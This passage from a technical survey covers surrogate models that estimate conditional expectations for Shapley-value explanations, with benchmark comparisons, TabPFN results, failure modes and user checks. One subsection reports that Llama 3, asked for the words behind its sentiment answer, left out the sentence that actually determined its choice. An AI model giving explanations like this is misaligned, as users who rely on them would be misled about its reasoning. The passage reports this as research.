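STRIPE-X still depends on the evaluator. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which the evaluator wrongly treats one noise feature as proof of label 1 and another as proof of label 0. An explanation that shows whichever noise feature matches the label then gets a perfect EVAL-X score. Puli and colleagues also suspect evaluator error in the retinal photograph results in *Don't be fooled*, where small selections scored better than the full image.

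### Explanations written by a language model

Puli and colleagues then looked for encoding in explanations that nobody had designed to encode. They generated 10,000 short reviews, each with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the movie. The second sentence either confirmed the description or told the reader to swap the adjectives, so it determined which adjective applied to the movie. They asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, for the sentiment about the movie and the words it based its answer on.

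In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the movie but left out the second sentence. For a review that called the day "resplendent" and the movie "hollow", it selected "hollow". When the second sentence reversed the adjectives, it selected "resplendent". The second sentence determined the choice both times, but a user who saw only the selected word would not know it mattered.

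With fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 as the evaluator and the penalty network, the explanations scored −0.497 on EVAL-X. Guessing scores −0.69, so EVAL-X alone did not reveal a problem. STRIPE-X subtracts the estimated mutual information, 0.114, multiplied by a large weight α, which lowers the score to −2.78. Any α above about 1.7 would put the score below −0.69, so the explanations would score worse than guessing even with a much smaller weight.

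The prompt may have encouraged the omission, because it told Llama 3 to select as few words as possible while including all the words it had looked at. The reviews followed a single template, and the scores cover only the five most common patterns of selection, so the experiment cannot show how often language models encode in ordinary use.

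## How close do trained models come to the true conditional expectation?

A surrogate's explanations and an evaluator's scores can only be as accurate as the model's estimates for partial inputs. To check those estimates, researchers need the true conditional expectation or a substitute for it.

### Four ways to measure accuracy

In a simulation, researchers choose the distribution of the features, so they can calculate the conditional expectation as precisely as they like. This is easiest for Gaussian (bell-curve) features, because a short formula gives the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones.

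*MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of models that work with data over space and time, includes simulated data with exact formulas of this kind. But its value for a subset is the classifier's output at the average completed input, which can differ from the average output. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if x2 is above one half and 0 otherwise. In the toy data, x2 averages 0.8 when x1 = 1, so the benchmark's value is 1, while the conditional expectation is 0.8. A perfect surrogate could therefore look inaccurate when compared with the benchmark's values.

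For real data with a few yes-or-no features, researchers can check the model's predictions against averages over matching rows, as in the drug-use survey. If too few rows match, they can compare the predictions with those of a separate model trained on each feature subset, though these models also have errors.

Images have too many subsets for either check, so only the loss on held-out data is left. An unknown part of this loss is irreducible, so we cannot tell from it how close the best method is to the true conditional expectation. But the irreducible part cannot be larger than the best method's loss, so any other method's own error must be at least the difference between its loss and the best method's, apart from sampling error.

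The loss measures errors in v(S), and these do not translate directly into errors in the Shapley values. Here are three possible surrogates for the toy model at x = (1,1), all correct when both features are visible or both are hidden:

| v({1}) | v({2}) | Shapley value of x1 | Shapley value of x2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 (correct) | 1.0 (correct) | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
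| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last two surrogates have equally large squared errors, but the errors in the second row cancel out. In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Lars Olsen and colleagues compared the two measures in simulations where they could compute both. Methods with a low loss also tended to have accurate Shapley values, although the two rankings were not identical.

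### Checks against counts

Frye and colleagues compared their surrogate with marginal removal and with a generative model on four datasets. The table gives the squared loss on test data, and the ± figures are standard deviations over ten training runs.

| Dataset | Marginal removal | Generative model | Surrogate | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 ± 0.0007 | 0.0441 ± 0.0002 | 0.0436 |
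| Abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 ± 0.0009 | 0.0200 ± 0.0001 | unknown |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 ± 0.0006 | 0.0250 ± 0.0001 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 ± 0.0005 | 0.0121 ± 0.0001 | unknown |

On the drug survey, the surrogate's loss was 0.0005 above the optimum. The square root of this excess gives a typical error of about two percentage points in the predicted probability. By the same calculation, the error is 10 points for the generative model and 14 for marginal removal.

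The surrogate also had the lowest loss on the other three datasets and varied less between runs. Its training minimises the same loss that the table reports, whereas the generative model learns the distribution of the data without using f. The lowest achievable loss is unknown, though, so the surrogate's loss of 0.0121 on handwritten digits could be almost all irreducible or mostly its own error.

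In larger problems, researchers can also check some of a surrogate's estimates by averaging over matching records. Richman and Wüthrich had 678,007 insurance records, enough to average the original model's predictions over all drivers of a given age. When they gave their surrogate only the driver's age, its output stayed close to these averages and to the observed claim rates.

Marginal removal gave quite different results for young drivers. In the French system, a driver starts at a bonus-malus level of 100% and drops five points for each year without an accident, so no one under 25 has reached the lowest level, 50%. Marginal removal still combines young drivers with that level. The two methods gave similar results when only the bonus-malus level was visible.

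They also hid features, one at a time and all together, and measured how much worse the surrogate predicted claims. Hiding all nine features raised the loss by 6.70%, and hiding the bonus-malus level alone raised it by 4.50%. Hiding population density raised the loss by 0.04%, and hiding the area code lowered it by 0.01%. These two features carry nearly the same information, so either can replace the other. When they added features one at a time, whichever of the two came first lowered the loss by 0.21% to 0.25%, and the second made almost no difference. A correct conditional expectation should behave this way, but the pattern does not show how large the surrogate's errors are.

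### Checks against separate models

Jethani and colleagues tested EVAL-X on their three simulated datasets. They trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets of the 11 features, then scored the features chosen by REAL-X, L2X, INVASE and BASE-X, once with EVAL-X and once with the separate models. The measure was AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

EVAL-X always gave lower scores than the separate models, by 0.011 to 0.027 on dataset 1 and by at most 0.005 on the other two. REAL-X came first on every dataset under both evaluations. Jethani and colleagues conclude that the trend among methods is the same under both, which is nearly right. On dataset 1, L2X scored slightly higher than INVASE under EVAL-X (0.742 against 0.740) but lower under the separate models (0.759 against 0.767). Small differences in EVAL-X scores are therefore not reliable evidence that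 one method is better.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the predictions. In the toy example with x1 visible, an evaluator that returned 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2 would get the same AUROC, even though its probabilities were wrong.

### A comparison on simulated data

Olsen and colleagues carried out a much broader comparison, with six classes of methods:

| Class | How it estimates v(S) |
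| --- | --- |
| Independence | marginal removal |
| Empirical | fills the gaps from training rows with similar visible values |
| Parametric | assumes a type of distribution, such as Gaussian, and draws the hidden values from it |
| Generative | learns the distribution of the hidden values with trees or a neural network |
| Separate regression | fits one model per subset to the outputs of f |
| Surrogate regression | fits one model for all subsets to the outputs of f |

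The simulations used eight Gaussian features, with a correlation of ρ^|i−j| between features i and j and ρ set to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. Seven formulas generated the outcome, ranging from a weighted sum of the features to formulas with added cosines and products of feature pairs. In each case, f was trained on 1,000 rows, and the estimated Shapley values for 250 predictions were compared with the true ones.

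Marginal removal did well at ρ = 0, where it is correct by definition, but was often the worst method at high correlations. Parametric methods were the most accurate in most settings with correlated features. They had an advantage because they assumed a Gaussian or near-Gaussian distribution and the data were Gaussian. Among the other classes, generative methods generally did best at low to moderate correlations. Separate regressions improved as the correlation rose and overtook the generative methods at ρ = 0.9.

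Surrogates were usually less accurate than the best separate regressions. When the features were correlated and the outcome was a plain weighted sum of them, surrogates and marginal removal were the least accurate methods. The Olsen network, which receives the mask as extra inputs, was generally the best surrogate, but in the two designs with cosines and products, a random forest trained on all the masked rows matched or beat both neural networks.

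The ranking of the methods hardly changed when the training set had 100, 5,000 or, in some designs, 20,000 rows. Marginal removal did relatively better with 100 rows, which were too few to learn the dependence between features, and relatively worse with more. Some separate regressions improved with the larger samples, but the surrogates did not catch up.

The type of distribution mattered more. With skewed, heavy-tailed features, the Gaussian method was no longer the best, and a generative network ranked second to a method that assumed the correct distribution.

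### Real datasets

All the simulations had eight features, so the evidence about larger numbers of features comes from real data. Olsen and colleagues used models that predicted the age of abalone, the progression of diabetes, the quality of red wine, and whether a person in the census earned more than $50,000. The table gives the squared loss on test data for some of the methods, with the number of features in brackets. The type of model used for the best separate regression varies by dataset.

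| Method | Abalone (7) | Abalone (8) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Census (14) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal removal | 8.679 | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Generative network | 1.182 | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Best separate regression | 1.169 | 1.185 | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| Random forest surrogate | 1.281 | 1.311 | 0.143 | 0.085 | – |
| Frye network | 1.244 | 1.320 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |
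| Olsen network | 1.169 | 1.192 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |

On the abalone data, where the measurements have an average correlation of 0.89, every method in the table had a far lower loss than marginal removal, and the Olsen network tied with the best separate regression on seven features. On the census data, both networks did worse than marginal removal. Given the best method's loss of 0.026, the Frye network's own error is at least 0.059, which corresponds to a typical error of at least 24 percentage points in the predicted probability. The typical error is at least 14 points for the Olsen network and at least 12 for marginal removal. These figures are rough because the test set contained only 162 people.

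Frye and colleagues' own surrogate had beaten marginal removal by 27% on an earlier version of the census task. But they explained a neural network and tuned their surrogate, while Olsen and colleagues explained boosted trees (a sequence of small decision trees that correct one another's errors) and skipped tuning on real data to save time. Olsen and colleagues' score also gave every subset equal weight, which matches the training of the Olsen network but not the Frye network. The results show that a published design does not guarantee accuracy, but they do not show that surrogates must fail with 14 features.

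Separate regressions did best when they had the same form as f. The wine model was a random forest, and separate random forests explained it best. For diabetes, f was a linear model and the features were roughly Gaussian, so the conditional expectation was close to linear. Ordinary linear regressions reached the lowest loss, 0.126, in 1.9 seconds.

### Running time

Methods that sample hidden values ran f up to 15,875,000 times to explain 250 predictions with eight features, because each prediction required 250 samples for each of the 254 subsets other than the empty and full ones. Regression methods ran f only on the 1,000 training rows.

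| Method | Training | Explaining 250 predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian sampling | almost none | 37 minutes |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1 minute 39 seconds | under a second |
| Frye network | almost 14 hours | 2 seconds |
| Olsen network | 7.5 hours | 2 seconds |

Projection pursuit regression adds up smooth curves, each fitted to a weighted sum of the features. The Olsen network's 7.5 hours include trying nine settings, so training it once would take about 50 minutes. The other network's time includes trying six. Even counting all 7.5 hours, the Olsen network would save time over Gaussian sampling after about 3,000 predictions. But this f was slow to run, and with a fast linear model all 15,875,000 runs took about three seconds.

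On the seven-feature abalone data, the Olsen network took almost four days to reach the loss that projection pursuit reached in just over two minutes. On the 14-feature census data, the networks were faster, taking about three and a half days compared with 35 for separate boosted trees and 98 for separate random forests. Most of the 98 days were spent on tuning, however. Random forests with default settings took about 13 hours to train and scored 0.028, compared with 0.027 with tuning.

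Olsen and colleagues recommend marginal removal when the features are almost independent, and a parametric method when its assumed distribution is roughly right. Otherwise, they suggest a generative method or separate regressions of the same form as f. They think surrogates can be useful when there are too many features for separate models, but expect the surrogates' accuracy to fall as the number of features grows.

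### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN needs no retraining, which makes it easier to run a separate regression for each feature subset. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024) explained TabPFN's own predictions this way, giving it only the visible columns for each subset. Olsen and Christensen used TabPFN to explain other models, and repeated the hardest of the earlier simulations and all five comparisons on real data.

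They also tested whether TabPFN could act as a surrogate, using one table for many subsets. In the simplest version, the table was complete and only the new input had missing values. In another, they also masked the table's rows so that TabPFN could learn from examples of every subset. A third version used a separate masked table for each subset size.

| Table given to TabPFN | Abalone (7) | Abalone (8) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Census (14) |
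| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per subset | 1.136 | 1.142 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |
| One per subset size, masked | 1.163 | 1.175 | 0.155 | 0.148 | – |
| One for all subsets, masked | 1.191 | 1.191 | 0.156 | 0.150 | – |
| One for all subsets, complete | 6.501 | 7.277 | 0.449 | 0.245 | 0.088 |

The first row is for a version of TabPFN also trained on real datasets, and the others are for the default version, trained only on synthetic ones.

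With one table per subset, TabPFN beat every earlier method on the first three datasets, but the gains were small, about 3% on either version of the abalone data. The comparison of four minutes with 12 hours overstates TabPFN's speed relative to the alternatives, because the 12 hours were for the generative network. Separate projection pursuit regressions took less than four minutes on the same data without a graphics processor, and their loss was only 4% higher than TabPFN's.

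Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse than the best method on the remaining datasets. This is accurate for the census data, where its loss was 0.029, against 0.026 for the best method. Running TabPFN once instead of averaging the usual eight passes gave the same loss in about 11 hours. But on the wine data, TabPFN's loss was 0.129, against 0.071 for separate random forests and 0.145 for marginal removal. Its improvement over marginal removal was therefore less than a quarter of that achieved by the random forests. Both the wine and census models were built from decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps, and TabPFN seems to suit smooth models better.

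The last row shows that a model can accept missing values and still estimate the conditional expectation poorly. TabPFN can handle gaps in a table, but when its input table contained no masked rows, its estimates were worse than those from marginal removal on three of the five datasets. Olsen and Christensen suspect that its training included too few tables with whole columns missing.

Masked rows helped a lot, but the number of rows limits this approach. The researchers kept each table to about 50,000 rows, which gives 197 examples per subset with eight features and only three with 14. Using a separate table for each subset size gives more examples of each subset, and it beat all the earlier methods on both abalone datasets. On the census data, they tried the masked tables only with single passes and got losses between 0.031 and 0.033.

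A commercial version of TabPFN accepts up to a million rows. With 14 features, that is about 61 rows per feature subset, though larger tables make each prediction slower. Olsen and Christensen propose training TabPFN further on tables with whole columns missing. Developers would have to do this only once and could then use the same network as a surrogate for many datasets.

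## When does the approximation break down?

Frye and colleagues' surrogate came very close to the best possible loss on the drug survey, but two networks of similar design did worse than marginal removal on the census data. Six causes can produce failures like these. More data or a larger network helps with some, but others remain no matter how long training lasts.

### One network for many functions

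A surrogate has to represent up to 2^d functions, one for each subset of the d features, and these can be more complicated than the model it approximates. The same problem arises in statistics when data have missing values. In *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values*, Le Morvan, Prost and colleagues (2020) studied outcomes that are a weighted sum of the features plus noise. Even then, the best prediction is a different function for each pattern of missing values. In their example, Y is x1 + x2 plus noise, and x2 is itself exp(x1) plus noise. If x2 is missing, the best prediction is x1 + exp(x1), which is not linear in x1.

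When the features are Gaussian, each of these functions is linear, but its coefficients depend on the pattern. With d features, the functions have 2^(d−1)(d + 2) coefficients in total, or 6,144 for 10 features and about 11.5 million for 20.

The toy example shows what happens if the surrogate is too simple. Suppose a developer fits a linear regression, replaces hidden values with zeros, appends the mask and hides each feature on the flip of a fair coin. When x2 is hidden, changing x1 from 0 to 1 should raise the prediction by 0.6. When x2 is visible, it should make no difference. But the regression has only one coefficient for x1, so it settles on a compromise. For the input (1,1), it returns:

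| Visible features | Correct value | Best linear surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1.12 |

More data would not change the last column, but adding products of the features and the mask entries as inputs would correct it. Le Morvan and colleagues show that such products can express the best predictor exactly for Gaussian features, though the number of products also grows exponentially.

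A neural network can learn how to combine the features and the mask. Under the same Gaussian assumption, one hidden layer with 2^d units is enough in theory. Smaller networks can work if the functions for different masks are similar, since even d units can divide the inputs into up to 2^d regions, each with its own linear formula.

The theory for linear regression with missing values overstates how much data a surrogate needs. With n rows and d features, fitting a separate linear model to each pattern of missing values gives an excess error of order 2^d/n, because each row has one fixed pattern. When training a surrogate, developers can apply any mask to a complete row, so all n rows can contribute to every subset. The network's capacity limits a surrogate more than the amount of data does. With few features, training a separate model for each subset avoids this limit.

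Some subsets may be too hard for any practical network. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) studies masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden words in any order. The models' training loss, like a surrogate's, is a weighted sum over all masks. Suppose the data list the colours of many points, followed by statements about which pairs differ in colour. Predicting the statements from the colours is easy, but inferring the colours from the statements can be extremely hard. The paper proves, assuming a conjecture from statistical physics, that no efficient algorithm can solve a substantial share of such problems at certain masking rates, even if it knows the exact distribution of the data.

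A text generator can avoid the hard cases by filling in the easy positions first. On Sudoku puzzles, this raised accuracy from under 7% to almost 90%. Shapley value calculations can't avoid the hard cases, because the formula uses every subset of features.

### Subsets that training rarely covers

The training loss weights each of the surrogate's errors by how often the corresponding mask and visible values occur. *Random features models* (2024) decomposes the lowest achievable error in the same way for data whose values go missing at random.

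In the toy example with fair coins, x1 = 1 is the only feature value given to the model in an eighth of the training examples. If the model returns 0.7 instead of 0.8 for those examples, the average loss rises from 0.1025 to 0.10375. A developer who monitored only the average loss would hardly notice the change, but the Shapley value of x1 would be wrong by a third.

Explanations of images often use masks that training almost never produces. Suppose a user wants the prediction from a compact 7 × 7 block of patches in the right half of a 14 × 14 grid. When training reveals 49 random patches, the chance that all 49 fall in the right half is less than one in 10^18. The surrogate has therefore learned from patches scattered across the whole image, and its accuracy on a compact block depends on how well it generalises.

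One remedy is to include such shapes in training. A developer could mix random blocks with scattered patches without changing the ideal solution, as long as the position of the blocks does not depend on the image. Blocks drawn around the main object would break this condition, and masks chosen by a selector can break it too.

More examples per subset also help. In Olsen and Christensen's simulations with eight features, giving TabPFN one masked table per subset size raised the number of examples of each subset from 197 to between 714 and 6,250. This made TabPFN the most accurate surrogate at every correlation level they tried.

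The choice of masks may also partly explain a result that seems to count against retraining. Sridhar and colleagues found that their added linear layer often reduced missingness bias more than fine-tuning on masked inputs. The fine-tuning hid each image patch or word with probability one half, so it would have included few inputs with most of their features hidden.

### Combinations that never occur

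If no input has a given set of visible values, the conditional expectation is undefined, and the training loss does not constrain the surrogate's output. If the two toy features always agreed, for example, the surrogate could return any number for (1,0). *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) similarly allows the model in its theory of text generation to return arbitrary probabilities for the hidden words when the visible words could not occur together.

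Explaining a real input avoids this problem, because all its visible values occur together. The problem arises when someone edits an input before explaining it, or when a model supplies some of the values. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that masked language models treat the hidden words as independent of one another, given the visible ones. If such a model filled in the two toy features that always agree at the same time, half of the pairs it produced would be impossible, and any prediction based on those impossible pairs would be extrapolation. Filling in one feature and then predicting the other from it would avoid the mistake.

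With continuous features, exact values rarely repeat, so rare combinations can't be sharply separated from impossible ones. Disagreement between surrogates trained from different random seeds is a warning sign, since they are more likely to differ where the data do not determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the approximation holds, because similar networks can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

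### Predictions that contradict one another

The laws of probability that favour conditional removal also provide a test of a surrogate. For any subset S and any feature i outside it, the true conditional expectations satisfy

v(S) = Σ p(x_i | x_S) v(S ∪ {i}),

where the sum runs over the possible values of feature i. In the toy example, the prediction with nothing visible is 0.5, which is the average of 0.8 and 0.2. If the surrogate returned 0.7 instead of 0.8, the average would be 0.45, so at least one of its predictions would have to be wrong. But if it also returned 0.3 instead of 0.2, the average would again be 0.5. A surrogate can therefore pass this test and still be inaccurate.

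Ordinary training does not enforce the identity, so a model's predictions can conflict. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives a small example with a two-word sentence where each word is "yes" or "no". Suppose a model gives the second word a 0.9 chance of being "yes", and the first word a 0.9 chance if the second is "yes". The chance of "yes yes" is then 0.81. If the model also gives the first word a 0.1 chance of being "yes", and the second a 0.1 chance if the first is "yes", the chance of "yes yes" calculated from these predictions is 0.01.

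*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains the conflict by counting free numbers. Three determine all the probabilities for such a sentence, but a model that predicts each word from the other has four, so its predictions can conflict. For ten words, the counts are 1,023 and 5,120. A model that predicts only from left to right has exactly as many free numbers as the probabilities require, so its predictions cannot conflict in this way, even before training.

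Young and colleagues tested UL2-20B, a masked language model with 20 billion parameters, on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. They varied which parts of a question they masked, but gave the model the masked words separately, so it always had the same information. On average, two masking patterns led to different answers 14% of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest probability under any of several patterns often improved accuracy, but the underlying predictions remained inconsistent.

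*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency by changing two words in a sentence, one at a time. For example, "brown cats" can become "white dogs" by changing either the colour or the animal first. The score for each step is the model's log-probability for the new word minus that for the old one. If the predictions come from one joint distribution, the scores on both routes must add up to the same total, which is the difference in log-probability between the two complete sentences.

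Across 300 random cases per model, the average gap between the routes ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 in five masked models. A gap of 0.7 means the two routes differ by a factor of two in their estimates of how much more likely the new sentence is. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did no better than the smaller ones. GPT-2, which predicts from left to right, had a gap of exactly zero.

An ideal masked model returns the true conditional probabilities, which are always consistent. *CONTESTS* notes that a masked model that predicts from counts of word sequences is consistent too. The inconsistency in real networks therefore shows that they have not reached the ideal solution, and Sana and colleagues go too far in attributing it to the way masked models learn.

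Another test is to change the order in which a model fills in a text. If the model's predictions are consistent, the log-probabilities of the words add up to the same total in every order. Kim and colleagues found that a masked diffusion model had a validation loss of 3.171 from left to right and 3.245 in random order. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (Taguchi, 2026) tested whether the difference between left-to-right and right-to-left totals reveals anything about the order of a text's sentences. On identical texts, one masked model ranked the original order well below the middle of all possible orders, and another ranked it slightly above. The difference mostly reflected each model's inconsistency.

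Making the predictions consistent may also make them more accurate. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* constructed a joint distribution whose predictions for single words nearly matched the original model's and occasionally had lower perplexity, meaning they gave the actual words higher probabilities.

All these tests used models that predict hidden words. A surrogate predicts the output of f instead, so its inconsistencies may be much larger or smaller.

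### Differences on complete inputs

A surrogate can differ from f even when every feature is visible. This error is easy to measure because both models can run on the same complete inputs. The usual correction sets v for the full subset to f(x). If this changes v by e, each feature's Shapley value changes by e/d, even if the feature had nothing to do with the error.

The linear surrogate above shows how little this can achieve. Its Shapley values for (1,1) are 0.16 for x1 and 0.45 for x2, while the correct values are 0.15 and 0.35. Replacing its output of 1.12 for the full subset with the correct 1 lowers both Shapley values by 0.06, to 0.11 and 0.39. They now add up to 0.5, as they should, but the value for x1 is less accurate.

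Correcting the outputs of f can also change its predictions on complete inputs. Sridhar and colleagues report that calibration improved accuracy at every masking rate they tried, including zero, so the calibrated model made different predictions from f on complete images. This is useful if the goal is a better classifier, but explanations of the calibrated model are no longer explanations of f.

Even if f accepts missing values, it may handle them badly when used without a surrogate. XGBoost, a widely used program for building boosted trees, has built-in support for missing values, but Sridhar and colleagues found that relying on this support made missingness bias worse on two medical datasets. Training f on random masks from the start is a safer way to avoid a second model. Covert and colleagues repeated their ViT Shapley experiments with a classifier trained this way and got similar results.

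### Shifted data and informative gaps

The conditional expectation depends on the population as well as on f. Suppose a hospital builds the toy surrogate on its own patients, whose two features agree 80% of the time, and then uses it in a clinic where they agree 60% of the time. The model f(x) = x2 is unchanged and still correct. For the clinic's patients, however, v({1}) at (1,1) should be 0.6, which gives Shapley values of 0.05 and 0.45. The surrogate still returns 0.8, which gives 0.15 and 0.35.

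The same effect occurs in *ShapShift* (2026), which explains why a model's average prediction differs between two populations. It approximates the model with a decision tree, which sorts inputs into groups. The model's average output within a group can differ between the populations because the group contains a different mix of inputs in each. The method reports this part of the change as unexplained and builds its trees to keep it small. For a mask-trained surrogate, the simplest remedy is to retrain on recent inputs. This needs only the outputs of f, whereas a masked predictor would also need new labels.

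Gaps in real data cause another problem, because values are often missing for a reason. Suppose that a sensor fails to record x2 in 40% of cases where x2 = 1 and in 10% of cases where x2 = 0. If x1 = 1 and x2 is missing, the probability that x2 = 1 is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.94.

A surrogate trained on random masks returns 0.8 because it treats missingness as uninformative. If x1 = 0, it returns 0.2, but the correct probability is 0.5.

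For an outcome that is a weighted sum of the features, *Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* (2022) shows exactly where the reason for a gap enters. With β for the weights and S for the features that are present, the best prediction is

β_0 + Σ β_j x_j + Σ β_k E[X_k | x_S, M = S],

where the first sum runs over the features that are present and the second over those that are missing. The last term is the expected missing value given both the visible values and the pattern of gaps. *NeuMiss networks* (2020) derives exact formulas for Gaussian data, including a case in which a value's own size affects whether it goes missing. *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (2025) extends the approach to models that predict probabilities, where the best prediction averages the probability over the possible missing values.

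Whether 0.8 or 0.94 is correct depends on why x2 is missing. An explanation hides x2 deliberately, so its absence is unrelated to its value and 0.8 is correct. A doctor predicting without the measurement should use 0.94. To get 0.94, developers have to train on records with their real gaps and mark those gaps differently from the ones they create for explanations, as Hu and colleagues did. Le Morvan and colleagues found in simulations that ordinary neural networks could handle informative gaps well when given the pattern of gaps as extra inputs.

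### How errors reach the Shapley values

All six causes can lead to errors in v(S), and the Shapley formula determines how much those errors affect the Shapley values. Lin and colleagues write each Shapley value as a weighted sum of v(S) over all subsets. The weights are positive and sum to 1 over subsets that contain the feature, and are negative and sum to −1 over the rest. So if no v(S) is off by more than e, each Shapley value is off by at most 2e.

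The toy surrogate returned 0.7 instead of 0.8, an error of 0.1, so the bound is 0.2. Each Shapley value changed by only 0.05, because v({1}) has a weight of ½ for x1 and −½ for x2. With more features, a single wrong subset matters less, since no weight is larger than 1/d in magnitude.

The surrogate's errors on different subsets can cancel or add up. If the surrogate is exact for the empty and full subsets and too high by the same amount for all the others, the Shapley values do not change. The worst case for a feature is a surrogate that is too high whenever the feature is visible and too low whenever it is hidden. If the error on any subset is at most e, the error in a Shapley value is at most 2e. Using exact values for the empty and full subsets lowers this bound to 2e(1 − 1/d) for d features, which halves it for two features but barely changes it for 196.

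Lin and colleagues also bound the error of a whole explanation, measured as the square root of the sum of squared errors. This error is at most 2√d times the largest error in v, and at most √(2/d) times the square root of the summed squared errors over all subsets. For the single error of 0.1 in the toy example, the bounds are 0.28 and 0.10, and the actual error is 0.07. They describe their bounds as conservative, but the simple bound of 2e can still be a useful warning. In the earlier example where 196 patches each contributed about 0.0046, an error of 0.01 in v could shift a patch's score by up to 0.02, about four times its true value.

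### Checks a user can run

The most direct check is to compare the surrogate's predictions with averages of f over new inputs that share the visible values, much as Richman and Wüthrich did for drivers of the same age. This comparison doesn't require labels or the distribution of the hidden features.

When too few inputs share all their visible values, a user can group them by one visible feature or by the surrogate's own output. Among masked inputs for which the surrogate returns about 0.7, for example, f should average about 0.7. But a surrogate that always returned the overall average of f would also pass the second version, so other checks are necessary too:

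1. Compare the surrogate with f on complete inputs, and compare its output with nothing visible with the average of f.
2. Calculate the loss separately for small, medium and large subsets, and for any special shapes the explanations use. Compare each result with the loss from marginal removal.
3. Choose a few subsets that strongly affect the explanation, and fit a separate model to the outputs of f for each. If a separate model has a clearly lower loss, the surrogate is inaccurate for that subset.
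4. Train a second surrogate from a different random seed and recalculate the Shapley values. If a feature's score changes by as much as its own size, the explanation gives little information about that feature.
5. Repeat the first three checks on recent inputs from the place where the model is in use.
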